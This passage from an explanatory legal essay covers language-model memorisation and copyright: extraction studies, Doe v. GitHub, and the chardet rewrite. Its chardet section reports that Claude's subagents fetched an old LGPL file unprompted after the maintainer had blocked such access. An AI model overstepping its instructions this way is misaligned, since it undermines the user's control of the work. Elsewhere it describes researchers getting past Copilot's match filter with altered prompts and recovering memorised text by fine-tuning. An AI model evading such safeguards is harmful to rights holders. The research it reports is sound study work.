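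The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question in *Like Company v. Google*. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That would support the Munich court's view on outputs, but it would not by itself mean that the weights are a copy.

### How researchers measure memorisation

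A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability that it will produce a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it will do so only about once in 194 attempts. A model must therefore give nearly every token a probability close to 1 to reproduce even a short paragraph reliably, which is why the "close to 100%" figure in the GEMA case was such strong evidence.

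In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 as a prompt and check whether it continues with the other 50. In the older version, the model generates its most likely token at each step, and researchers record a yes or no. A newer version calculates the probability of the exact continuation, which takes one run of the passage through the model and no repeated sampling. This requires access to the token probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

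Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used the newer version on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have trained on. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and works by the authors suing Meta. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They counted a passage as extracted if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token.

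Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model released in 2024, reproduced about 0.6 per cent of the passages sampled from Books3. But it had memorised some books far more extensively, including George Orwell's *1984*, which it had memorised almost in full. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. It gives the share of each book that falls within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

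| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

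All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is weak evidence that the weights contain it. Famous books are more likely to be in the weights, since other websites quote them at length. The developer's choices also matter. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, the share was about 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B but only 4 to 6 per cent in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

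Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires a prompt from the book for each piece, so it does not show that the whole book can be extracted. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the opening line of *Harry Potter*, and let it continue from its own output. With a little code to insert the chapter headings, the model produced the entire 304-page book almost word for word. The researchers stress that this is an extreme case.

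#### Undercounts and false alarms

Tests that require an exact match miss passages that the model reproduces with a changed comma or spelling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five small edits in 50 tokens. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. The effect can be much larger for a single passage. Llama 1 13B would give an exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* about one time in seven, but one very close to the original at least 71 per cent of the time.

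Other studies overestimate memorisation, because a capable model can guess common phrases it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by comparing Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2 32B's training data with articles written after its training ended. When they asked for only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 per cent of the passages from the older articles, but also about 1.8 per cent of those from the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable English.

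That is why researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that a widely discussed paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, ignores this standard. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books from commercial models after fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of texts). But it counted matches of only five words, pooled from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contained, and its prompts included detailed plot summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine passages of hundreds of consecutive words. The dispute matters in court because people planning copyright suits had contacted Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

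Most of this work comes from one overlapping group of researchers, and Cooper was employed by Microsoft until December 2025. But they publish their code, and their results do not consistently favour either side. Their strongest finding, that a model anyone could download contained a complete *Harry Potter* book, counts strongly against developers.

### Lemley and Cooper's prediction

The studies also show that a model can memorise text that nobody can extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave some book passages a probability that was tiny, but still far too high for text it had never seen. The model must have retained something of those passages, even though getting it to produce one would take too many attempts to be feasible. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to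 produce it.

In an article published in November 2026, Lemley and Cooper argue that US copyright law gives no clear answer to whether the model contains a copy of such a passage. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Courts have applied this definition to many technologies, but Writers Bloc, a newsletter about writing and AI, points out that a music file or a video game gives the same result every time, whereas a language model may or may not produce the work.

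Under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict, a model contains a copy of a work only if the work can be extracted easily. The statute's wording partly supports this test, since it is hard to say that people can perceive a work that nobody can extract. But the wording doesn't set a limit on how many attempts extraction may take. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would surely qualify as a copy. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a harder case, because the model yielded about an eighth of the book with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts, which only a user who already has the book could supply.

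The two authors think the result they predict would be unsatisfying as policy, and they suggest changes to the law. The 2025 study of 200 books, which both worked on, describes one problem. A company that publishes its model's weights distributes everything they contain, so the law may treat open models more harshly than closed ones. The researchers see no good policy reason for that, but they do not want blanket protection for open models, because developers can reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from their training data.

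Another difficulty with the functional test is that what counts as "straightforward" changes as extraction methods improve. In their 2025 study, the researchers assumed that a passage with a probability of 0.1 per cent might take a thousand attempts to extract. They have since found that a different way of searching the model's likely outputs can often recover a nearly exact version of such a passage in a single attempt. A model could thus become a copy of a book years after its release because somebody published a better search method.

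### Conditions that attach work by work

Under both the Munich court's approach and Lemley and Cooper's, a model is a copy of only some of its training works, and a licence condition would apply on this ground only to those works. If tests show that the company's model can recite 40 of the volunteers' 10,000 files, the company would need permission to distribute copies of those 40, but this ground would not require permission for the other 9,960.

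The volunteers would have to prove memorisation for each file. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think this makes class actions a poor fit for such claims, since a model may contain one author's book but not another's. Proof is particularly hard for a dataset of short texts, because an annotation of two or three sentences may barely reach 37 words, and below that length memorisation is difficult to distinguish from a good guess. If the company publishes the weights, the volunteers can run the tests themselves. If it only sells access, they may have to sue before they can see the token probabilities.

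The volunteers also face a problem that GEMA did not, because their licence allows copying. GEMA had given OpenAI no permission, so storing the lyrics was enough to infringe. Even if every court accepted the Munich court's view of storage, a company that kept the weights on its own servers would not break the volunteers' share-alike term. The company could break that term only by publishing the weights or by giving users outputs adapted from the files.

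Companies that publish weights are therefore the most exposed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, and a court could treat each download as a separate distribution of *Harry Potter*. Getty's appeal could have a similar effect in the UK. Taylor Wessing points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the country, so a win for Getty presumably wouldn't affect a model that people use through a website hosted abroad. That would be an odd outcome for share-alike licensors, who generally want developers to publish more.

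#### What compliance would involve

If the weights contain 40 unaltered files under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, the company must credit the authors, keep the notices and link to the licence when it shares the weights. The share-alike duty does not apply to exact copies. The company could probably comply by publishing a list of the 40 files and their authors with the weights, and it could license the rest of the model as it liked.

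If the model has memorised the files in altered form, the volunteers can argue that it contains adaptations, which the company must license under the same terms. The company could offer the share-alike licence for the 40 altered files alone. The volunteers would reply that the whole model is the adaptation, because nobody can separate the numbers that encode their files from the rest. No court has decided between these readings. The company's reading fits the work-by-work approach better, since it would be strange to find that a model contains only 40 files and then apply their licence to the whole model.

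The same dispute would arise under the GPL, which requires the entire work to be licensed under its terms. A developer whose model had memorised one GPL program could argue that the weights merely contain a copy of that program, and could supply the program's source code with them. Attaching licence conditions work by work doesn't resolve this dispute, but it greatly reduces the number of programmers who can raise it.

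The ban on surveillance may benefit more than the share-alike term. If the weights contain the volunteers' files, a police force that installs the model on its own computers copies those files. A ban worded as a limit on copying for surveillance could then apply to the police directly, without privity, even though they never visited the volunteers' website or agreed to any terms. Such a ban is also more closely tied to an exclusive right than Blizzard's ban on bots was. But this works only for files that the model has memorised, and only against people who copy the weights.

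#### Would filtering or retraining end the duty?

Many developers put filters on their products to stop a model from reproducing protected text. On the Munich court's reasoning, a filter would prevent infringing outputs but leave the copy in the weights. Under Lemley and Cooper's functional test, a filter might also keep a hosted model from counting as a copy, because a work that the filter blocks is not straightforward to extract. It would make little difference for a published model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

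A chatbot's refusal to recite a text is also poor evidence that the text is absent from the model's weights. Cooper describes an experiment in which a colleague fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorised in its original training. Neither a volunteer nor the company's lawyers should rely on ordinary prompts to rule out memorisation.

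Retraining the model without the 40 files would remove the copies, and the company would owe the volunteers nothing under their licence for distributing the new version. It would still be liable for distributing the old one in breach of the licence, and it could not recall weights already downloaded. Version 4.0 of CC BY-SA automatically restores a lost licence if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it, which is usually enough time to add a missing credit but not to retrain a large model. The company would more likely withdraw the weights first and retrain later.

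The company may not even have to give up the files. If it removes duplicates and trains in a way that reduces memorisation, the new model can learn from all 10,000 files without being able to reproduce any of them, and it would then contain no copy for the licence to govern.

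## Doe v. GitHub: open-source licences against a code model

A model that reproduces a memorised program usually leaves out the author's name and licence. Many open-source licences require little more than keeping those notices, so a model's output can breach the licence even when the author was happy for anyone to use the code. *Doe v. GitHub*, the American case that most directly tests open-source terms against a trained model, concerns this omission.

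In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The appeals court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), summarises their complaint. The programmers had published code on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. The defendants had used GitHub's public projects to train Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and GitHub sold Copilot, which ran on a modified version of Codex. The programmers said Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the required notices. They relied on six licences: the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, which have no copyleft, and three from the GPL family.

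### Why the programmers did not plead infringement

The programmers did not claim copyright infringement, the obvious claim for someone whose code a company has copied. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that they could not bring some of the infringement claims seen in other AI cases because their licences let anyone use the code. This is only a partial explanation, because after *Jacobsen* they could still have argued that outputs without the notices broke the licences' conditions and so infringed.

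The plaintiffs had practical reasons not to claim copyright infringement. American authors must register a work before suing for infringement, and few programmers do. An infringement claim would also have invited a fair use defence. Each programmer would have had to show that a particular output copied protected parts of a particular program, which would have made a class action difficult.

The programmers relied instead on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law aimed at online piracy. The section protects copyright management information, which means the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering this information without permission, and distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. The defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that doing so will enable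 or conceal infringement.

Courts have generally not required registration for these claims, and the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The 2022 complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one output that violated the statute three times, by omitting the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. At $2,500 per violation, the minimum came to $9 billion.

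A win would have given programmers something close to a right of attribution, with a fixed payment for each breach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the defendants on this point, objected to that outcome. EFF (2025) stressed that the programmers did not claim that Copilot's code infringed their copyright.

### What the trial judge dismissed

In his first ruling, in May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court in northern California let the main notice claim and the claim for breach of the open-source licences proceed. But he ruled that the programmers could not seek damages, because none had shown Copilot reproducing their own code.

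Three of the five plaintiffs then prompted Copilot with the opening lines of their own files. One plaintiff's code was under version 3 of the GPL, and Copilot continued it with text that matched the original except for a few cosmetic differences. The defendants objected that the plaintiffs had manufactured their own injury. In January 2024, Tigar rejected this objection and let the three seek damages (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

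But the new examples also undermined the notice claim. The defendants argued that section 1202(b) applies only when someone strips the notices from an identical copy, and the programmers' examples were near-copies. Their complaint also said that Copilot's output was more often a modification than a verbatim copy. Tigar accepted the argument and gave the programmers one more chance to plead the claim.

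The plaintiffs came back with two new pieces of evidence. One was a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code, which they said proved that Copilot could produce such matches. The other was *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text is repeated more often in their training data, and when prompts are longer. Neither persuaded Tigar. In his June 2024 *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the existence of a filter did not make it likely that Copilot would reproduce these plaintiffs' code. The Carlini study had not tested their code, and it reported that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". He dismissed the notice claim for good.

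| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy; request for a declaration | Dismissed for good, May 2023 |
| Fraud, false designation of origin, interference with contracts, consumer privacy, two other kinds of notice claim | Dismissed, May 2023; absent from the amended complaint |
| Interference with future business, unjust enrichment, negligence, unfair competition | Dismissed as pre-empted by copyright law, January 2024 |
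| Removal of notices, section 1202(b) | Dismissed for good, June 2024; upheld on appeal, September 2026 |
| Breach of the open-source licences | Still alive, against all defendants |
| Breach of contract by selling licensed code | Still alive, against GitHub only |

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Other trial judges had disagreed about whether the statute requires identical copies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024) lists decisions from Texas and Nevada that found no such requirement, and no appeals court had ruled on the point. Tigar therefore let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over. In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to hear the appeal. It ruled on 16 September 2026.

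The court first considered standing, the rule that a federal claimant must have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one. It rejected the defendants' argument that the programmers had neither, because the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit. Other licensors may therefore be able to sue before they have evidence that a model copied their work.

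The programmers still lost, because section 1202(b) forbids people to "remove or alter" notices. As Miller read the complaint, Copilot generates new code that never carried the notices. A claimant must therefore allege facts showing that the defendants removed or altered the notices on copies of existing works, and a similar work that lacks them is not enough.

This differs slightly from Tigar's rule, because he asked how closely the output matched the original, while the appeals court asked whether anyone had removed anything. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, welcomed the decision. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes, however, that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, and that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright.

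The court's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "remove". Someone who retypes a program from memory and leaves out the author's name may well infringe copyright, but has not removed a notice from anything. If the omission alone were enough, many ordinary infringements would also violate the DMCA, with statutory damages of at least $2,500 each. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers, though the plaintiffs were programmers too.

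The reading is harder to accept when the output is nearly verbatim, as the programmers alleged. An author loses as much credit when a model reproduces memorised work without its notice as when someone photocopies the work and cuts off the name. If the weights contain a copy of the program, as the Munich court would hold, then the notices were lost somewhere between the original file and the weights. But that argument concerns training, and the Ninth Circuit did not consider it.

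#### The theory the court did not decide

The *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) also accused the defendants of intentionally stripping notices from the programmers' code while preparing it for training. This "input" theory fits the statute much better, because a developer that deletes the licence header from a downloaded file removes information from an existing copy.

The court declined to consider the theory because the programmers had forfeited it by failing to raise it properly in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. The court therefore did not decide whether the theory is right, and the volunteers with the 10,000 files could still try it against a company that had deleted their names and licence before training.

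They would face at least two difficulties, fair use and standing. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria rejected a similar claim in *Kadrey v. Meta* because he had already held that the training was fair use, so removing the notices could not have concealed any infringement. Standing is a difficulty because deleting notices inside a private dataset may never harm the author. In November 2024 one New York judge dismissed such a suit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story for lack of a concrete injury, while another let a claim against OpenAI by The Intercept proceed.

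### What the contract claims require

The two contract claims now return to Tigar's court. Tigar paused the case in September 2024, when the parties had only begun to exchange evidence, and ordered them to notify him within ten days of the appeal ruling. As of early December 2026, there was no reported decision on the merits of either claim.

OpenAI had tried to end the licence claim by arguing that the duties to keep notices were conditions, as in *Jacobsen*, so only a copyright claim could enforce them. In his June 2024 order, Tigar thought they probably were conditions. But, much like Judge Leal in *SFC v. Vizio*, he held that an owner may choose to sue for infringement or for breach of contract. OpenAI also argued that it was not responsible for Copilot because GitHub controlled it. Tigar let the claim against OpenAI stand because the programmers had alleged that the two companies ran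 Copilot as a joint venture and that Copilot could not work without Codex.

That got the claim past its first test. To win, they must prove that a contract existed, that the defendants broke it, and that the breach caused the programmers a loss.

*Acceptance* may be the hardest of these to prove, because nobody clicks "I agree" before downloading a public repository. A court can infer acceptance when someone does something that only the licence permits. But if fair use covers training, then training is poor evidence that the defendants accepted the licences. The programmers would have a stronger argument about outputs that reproduce substantial parts of their code, because those are harder to justify as fair use.

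GitHub can also argue that its terms of service gave it permission. They let it store, parse and analyse what users upload in order to provide and improve its service. If that includes training Copilot, GitHub did not need the open-source licences. But users can only grant rights they hold, and many repositories contain other people's code. It is also unclear whether permission given to GitHub extends to OpenAI. And the same terms prohibit GitHub from selling users' content, which is the basis of the second contract claim. GitHub would presumably reply that it sells access to a tool, not the programmers' code.

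*Breach* depends on the wording of each licence. The MIT License requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", which could literally include a training copy that never leaves the company. The other licences mostly require notice only when code is distributed, so private training would not breach them. Outputs are a better basis for the contract claim, which reaches further than the notice claim because the licences cover modified versions as well as exact copies. The notice claim failed in January 2024 because of small differences between the outputs and the original code, but those differences would not necessarily matter here. The appeals court's statement that Copilot creates "new works" doesn't settle the question, since a new work can still be a derivative work. The programmers would still have to show that Copilot copied enough protected code in a suggestion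 to need permission, and a few routine lines would not be enough.

*Damage* is the usual problem for people who give their work away, and Tigar made it harder in June 2024 by ruling out punitive damages and any claim to the profits the defendants made from the breach. He acknowledged that an appeals court had allowed such profits under California law, but thought it had misread an earlier case in which the contract itself provided for that kind of remedy. A data licence could therefore include a claim to the licensee's profits, though a court might still refuse to enforce it. The programmers may do better by asking for an order that Copilot supply the missing notices.

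Such an order would also help the programmers answer a pre-emption defence. In January 2024 Tigar held that copyright law displaced the claim that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves by training on licensed code, because that claim was essentially about unauthorised copying and derivative works. The defendants could argue that copyright law displaces the contract claims too, as the trial court held of Jacobsen's. The programmers' best answer is that they want the defendants to do something copyright law does not generally require for programs, which is to give credit. The same kind of argument worked for SFC against Vizio.

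### How often code models repeat licensed code

The programmers' strongest argument concerns outputs, so much of their case depends on how often a model reproduces licensed code. GitHub made the first measurement in 2021, when its researcher Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial of Copilot. An automatic search flagged 473 of them, about 0.1 per cent, for substantial overlap with the training code. After removing repeats and trivial matches such as standard lists of numbers, Ziegler was left with 41 cases in which Copilot had recited its training code, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used it.

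That rate is low for one user, but a million users would receive about 100,000 recitations a week, mostly of the same widely copied code. Each of the 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. A developer of an obscure project therefore had little reason to expect Copilot to recite the project's code, which may be why the plaintiffs had to prompt Copilot with their own files.

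In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models the beginnings of existing open-source functions and counted how often the output was "strikingly similar" to the original, meaning too close to be plausibly explained by independent creation. Even for the best-performing models, the rate was between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent. Most models could not reliably name the right licence for the code they had reproduced, and they did worst with copyleft licences, which impose the most duties.

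These rates are higher than Ziegler's partly because Ziegler observed ordinary use, while LiCoEval began each prompt with code that had a known continuation. An adversarial test produced a much higher rate still. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen recovered 47 per cent of a set of training samples from CodeGen, an open-weight code model. But they had selected samples that seemed likely to be extractable, so the figure does not mean that the model had memorised half its training data.

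In a lawsuit, the rate of copying in ordinary use is the best evidence of how many people a product has harmed, while adversarial tests are better evidence of what the weights contain. All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, most of which completed short passages. Coding agents now write whole programs, which gives them more opportunities to repeat training code, but developers may have become better at removing duplicates from training data. The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to the current rate, which could be higher or lower.

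### Filters and code references

According to the complaint, GitHub responded to the problem in July 2022 by adding a filter to Copilot that users can choose to turn on. The filter compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Programmers whose code is on GitHub have no equivalent setting to stop Copilot from repeating their work.

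A filter avoids the duty to attribute by withholding the code, but only when it detects a match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, got around Copilot's filter by making small changes to the prompt so that the output differed in style, for example in its variable names. A text filter will also miss code that has been rewritten to do the same thing, though such a rewrite may not need a licence.

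Code referencing comes closer to what the licences require. The tool shows the user where the matching public code is, rather than hiding the match, so that the user can find its licence and comply. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* recommends that companies use one or both features, because a user who publishes code without the required notices may also be liable for breach of contract. *Doe v. GitHub* will not decide whether users are liable, since the programmers sued only the companies that make the tools.

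How much a reference helps the user depends on the licence. A user can comply with the MIT License by copying the notice into the finished program. The GPL requires more than keeping the notice, and a company that doesn't want copyleft to cover its own program has to reject the suggestion.

It is less clear whether a reference fulfils the toolmaker's own duties. The MIT License requires its notice to be in the copy itself, and a link beside the copy does not quite meet that requirement. CC BY-SA, by contrast, allows attribution in any reasonable manner, including a link to a page with the required information. If the company in the volunteers' case added such links whenever its model repeated one of their files, it would probably satisfy their attribution term. But it would first need a searchable index of the files, with their authors and licences.

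## The chardet rewrite: does an old licence follow code written by a model?

In March 2026, a dispute began over a model's rewrite of chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text and has more than 130 million downloads a month. The new code looked almost nothing like the code it replaced, whereas the programmers who sued GitHub complained about outputs that closely matched their code.

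Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ detector into Python, and released it under the LGPL. A closed-source program may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to Python's standard library, but could not because of the LGPL. Blanchard could not change the licence alone because other people owned parts of the code. Debian's copyright file for the package lists Blanchard, Pilgrim, Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation and Ian Cordasco, a former maintainer.

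On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a ground-up rewrite under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code, and the rewrite took five days. Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared to object that the change was "an explicit violation of the LGPL" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). He said it was irrelevant that this was a complete rewrite, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code.

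### What Claude saw

Blanchard gave Claude an empty repository, a list of requirements and an instruction not to use GPL or LGPL code. The new version had to keep chardet's name and work with programs written for the old one. In his first reply to Pilgrim, he said he had started with "no access to the old source tree". The session transcripts, which Blanchard later published with a commentary, show that this was not quite right. He blocked Claude's attempts to list the old files on the first day, but Claude read some of them afterwards.

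| Old files | Why Claude read them | What it took from them |
|---|---|---|
| List of encodings | Blanchard told it to | Which era each encoding belongs to |
| Training script and language list | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions; which languages use which encodings |
| Package entry file | Blanchard asked for a speed comparison with old versions | Names and types of function parameters |
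| Main detector class, 567 lines | Claude's subagents (helper processes) fetched it unprompted | A default threshold, a table of encoding names, public function signatures |

The last file weakens Blanchard's case the most, because it contains design patterns from Mozilla's original. But Claude had already finished the detection engine when it opened this file, and it never opened the old files that did most of the detecting. Blanchard also points out that 510 of the 567 lines are his, according to a tool that shows who last changed each line. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a maintainer who only tidies up one of Pilgrim's lines becomes the last person to have changed it.

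The old code was also in Claude's training data. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet from memory, Claude explained the overall design in detail but left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for three states that the real code identifies only by number.

### What the similarity scores prove

Blanchard compared chardet's versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores layout and variable names. Most earlier releases were between 81 and 99 per cent similar to the release before. Version 7.0.0 had an average similarity of 0.04 per cent to 6.0.0 and a maximum of 1.3 per cent. JPlag found three short matches, which were import statements, routine command-line code and a false alarm.

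The maximum is the more useful figure. The average was already only 3.3 per cent between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, although Blanchard accepts that 6.0.0 was still derivative. He had added a lot of new material around the old detection code, which lowered the average but left the maximum at 80 per cent.

Even a low maximum similarity score doesn't show that the new code is independent. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would score very low, yet most people would agree it was derived from the original. The LGPL covers versions "translated straightforwardly into another language". A model asked to change the style can do much the same within one language. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), which studies six copyleft projects, draws the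 same conclusion about rewrites that a model makes from the source.

Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is better evidence. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, and each updated its confidence score as it read the text. Version 7 passes the text through 12 stages, each of which gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. A close paraphrase of the old program would have kept more of its structure.

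### What Pilgrim would have to prove

A claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant copied protected expression. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and similarities between the two works. The claimant must also show that the works are substantially similar in the parts copyright protects.

Access would be easy to prove against Blanchard, who worked on the old code for over a decade and used a model that could describe it. But access alone is not infringement, and Pilgrim's objection is based on little else. The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when claimants had strong proof of access, but it abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020).

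The leading case on similarity between programs is *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. An Altai programmer had copied about 30 per cent of a program from code belonging to a former employer, Computer Associates. When Altai found out, it had eight other programmers rewrite the program without seeing the copied code. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the rewrite did not infringe. The court's test has three steps:

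1. *Abstraction.* Break the older program into levels, from individual lines of code up to its general purpose.
2. *Filtration.* At each level, remove what copyright does not protect. That includes ideas, public-domain material, and anything dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints such as compatibility.
3. *Comparison.* Compare what is left with the newer program.

Filtration would remove most of what the two versions of chardet share. The character substitutions are facts about encodings. Other programs rely on the names of chardet's functions, so a compatible replacement has to reuse them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of 11,500 lines of such declarations from Java was fair use. Blanchard found that detectors developed separately for Firefox and by Google and IBM use the same basic techniques, which suggests that those techniques are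 standard. Pilgrim's claim would be strongest for creative choices that the task did not require, such as grouping encodings by era, but Blanchard made that choice himself.

According to the project page of charset-normalizer, a rival library, chardet 7 took some of charset-normalizer's main ideas without acknowledgement, including first discarding any encoding that cannot decode the text. That may be a fair complaint about credit, but copyright does not protect ideas, so filtration removes these too.

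The lawyers who have commented mostly favour Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL, answered a question from Beasley (2026) on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution. He said he had seen nothing to persuade him that 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work of the LGPL versions. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks he is probably right (*The Chardet Controversy*). *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim, arguing that Blanchard's work with Claude gave him no right to relicense the codebase. That is true of the old code, but it matters only if 7.0.0 contains some of that code, and nobody has identified a protected part that remains. A contract claim would fail for the same reason, because the LGPL's duties cover only the library and works based on it.

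No court has tested these views. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis of the case that would take a long time, and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer. As of early December 2026, no result had been published and no lawsuit had been reported. Blanchard has kept releasing new versions, and chardet's package description says they "are not derivative of the original chardet code".

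### Can a model be a clean room?

In clean-room engineering, one team studies a program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from that specification. Compaq used this method to clone the basic software of IBM's personal computer in 1982. Copyright law does not require the method, but it provides very good evidence of independent work, since people who have never seen a program cannot have copied it.

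Blanchard admits that his rewrite lacked this separation. His own knowledge of the old code was acceptable because he was writing the specification. But Claude, which did the second team's job, had been trained on that code, so the rewrite cannot provide the main benefit of a clean room, which is proof that the writer had no access to the original.

Telling the model not to use the old code does not solve this. In 1976 a New York judge held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by subconsciously copying it in "My Sweet Lord". On the same reasoning, Blanchard would be liable for distributing any protected code that Claude reproduced from memory, even though he had told it not to. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) goes much too far in calling AI rewrites "clean-room by construction", because the workflow it describes begins by feeding the GPL source to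 the model.

Blanchard relies on *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit excused Connectix for copying Sony's PlayStation software while developing a compatible product. But Connectix needed to copy the code, and the court in *Ross* confirmed that convenience alone does not excuse copying. Blanchard may not need the defence, because the LGPL already lets people copy the library. Showing Claude a few files was therefore probably lawful, and the only question left is what ended up in the new version.

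The burden of proving copying stays with the claimant throughout, so Blanchard would not have to prove that his process was clean. But a defendant facing strong evidence of access and similarity will need to offer evidence of independent creation. To use an AI clean room as that evidence, the defendant has to show that the model never trained on the original, which is difficult because developers seldom disclose their training data. The claimant can show access more easily, and may only have to show that the code was widely available online or get the model to describe it. The secrecy of training data therefore weakens the rewriter's position on access, but Pilgrim's case would still lack the similarity needed to prove copying.

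### Code that nobody owns

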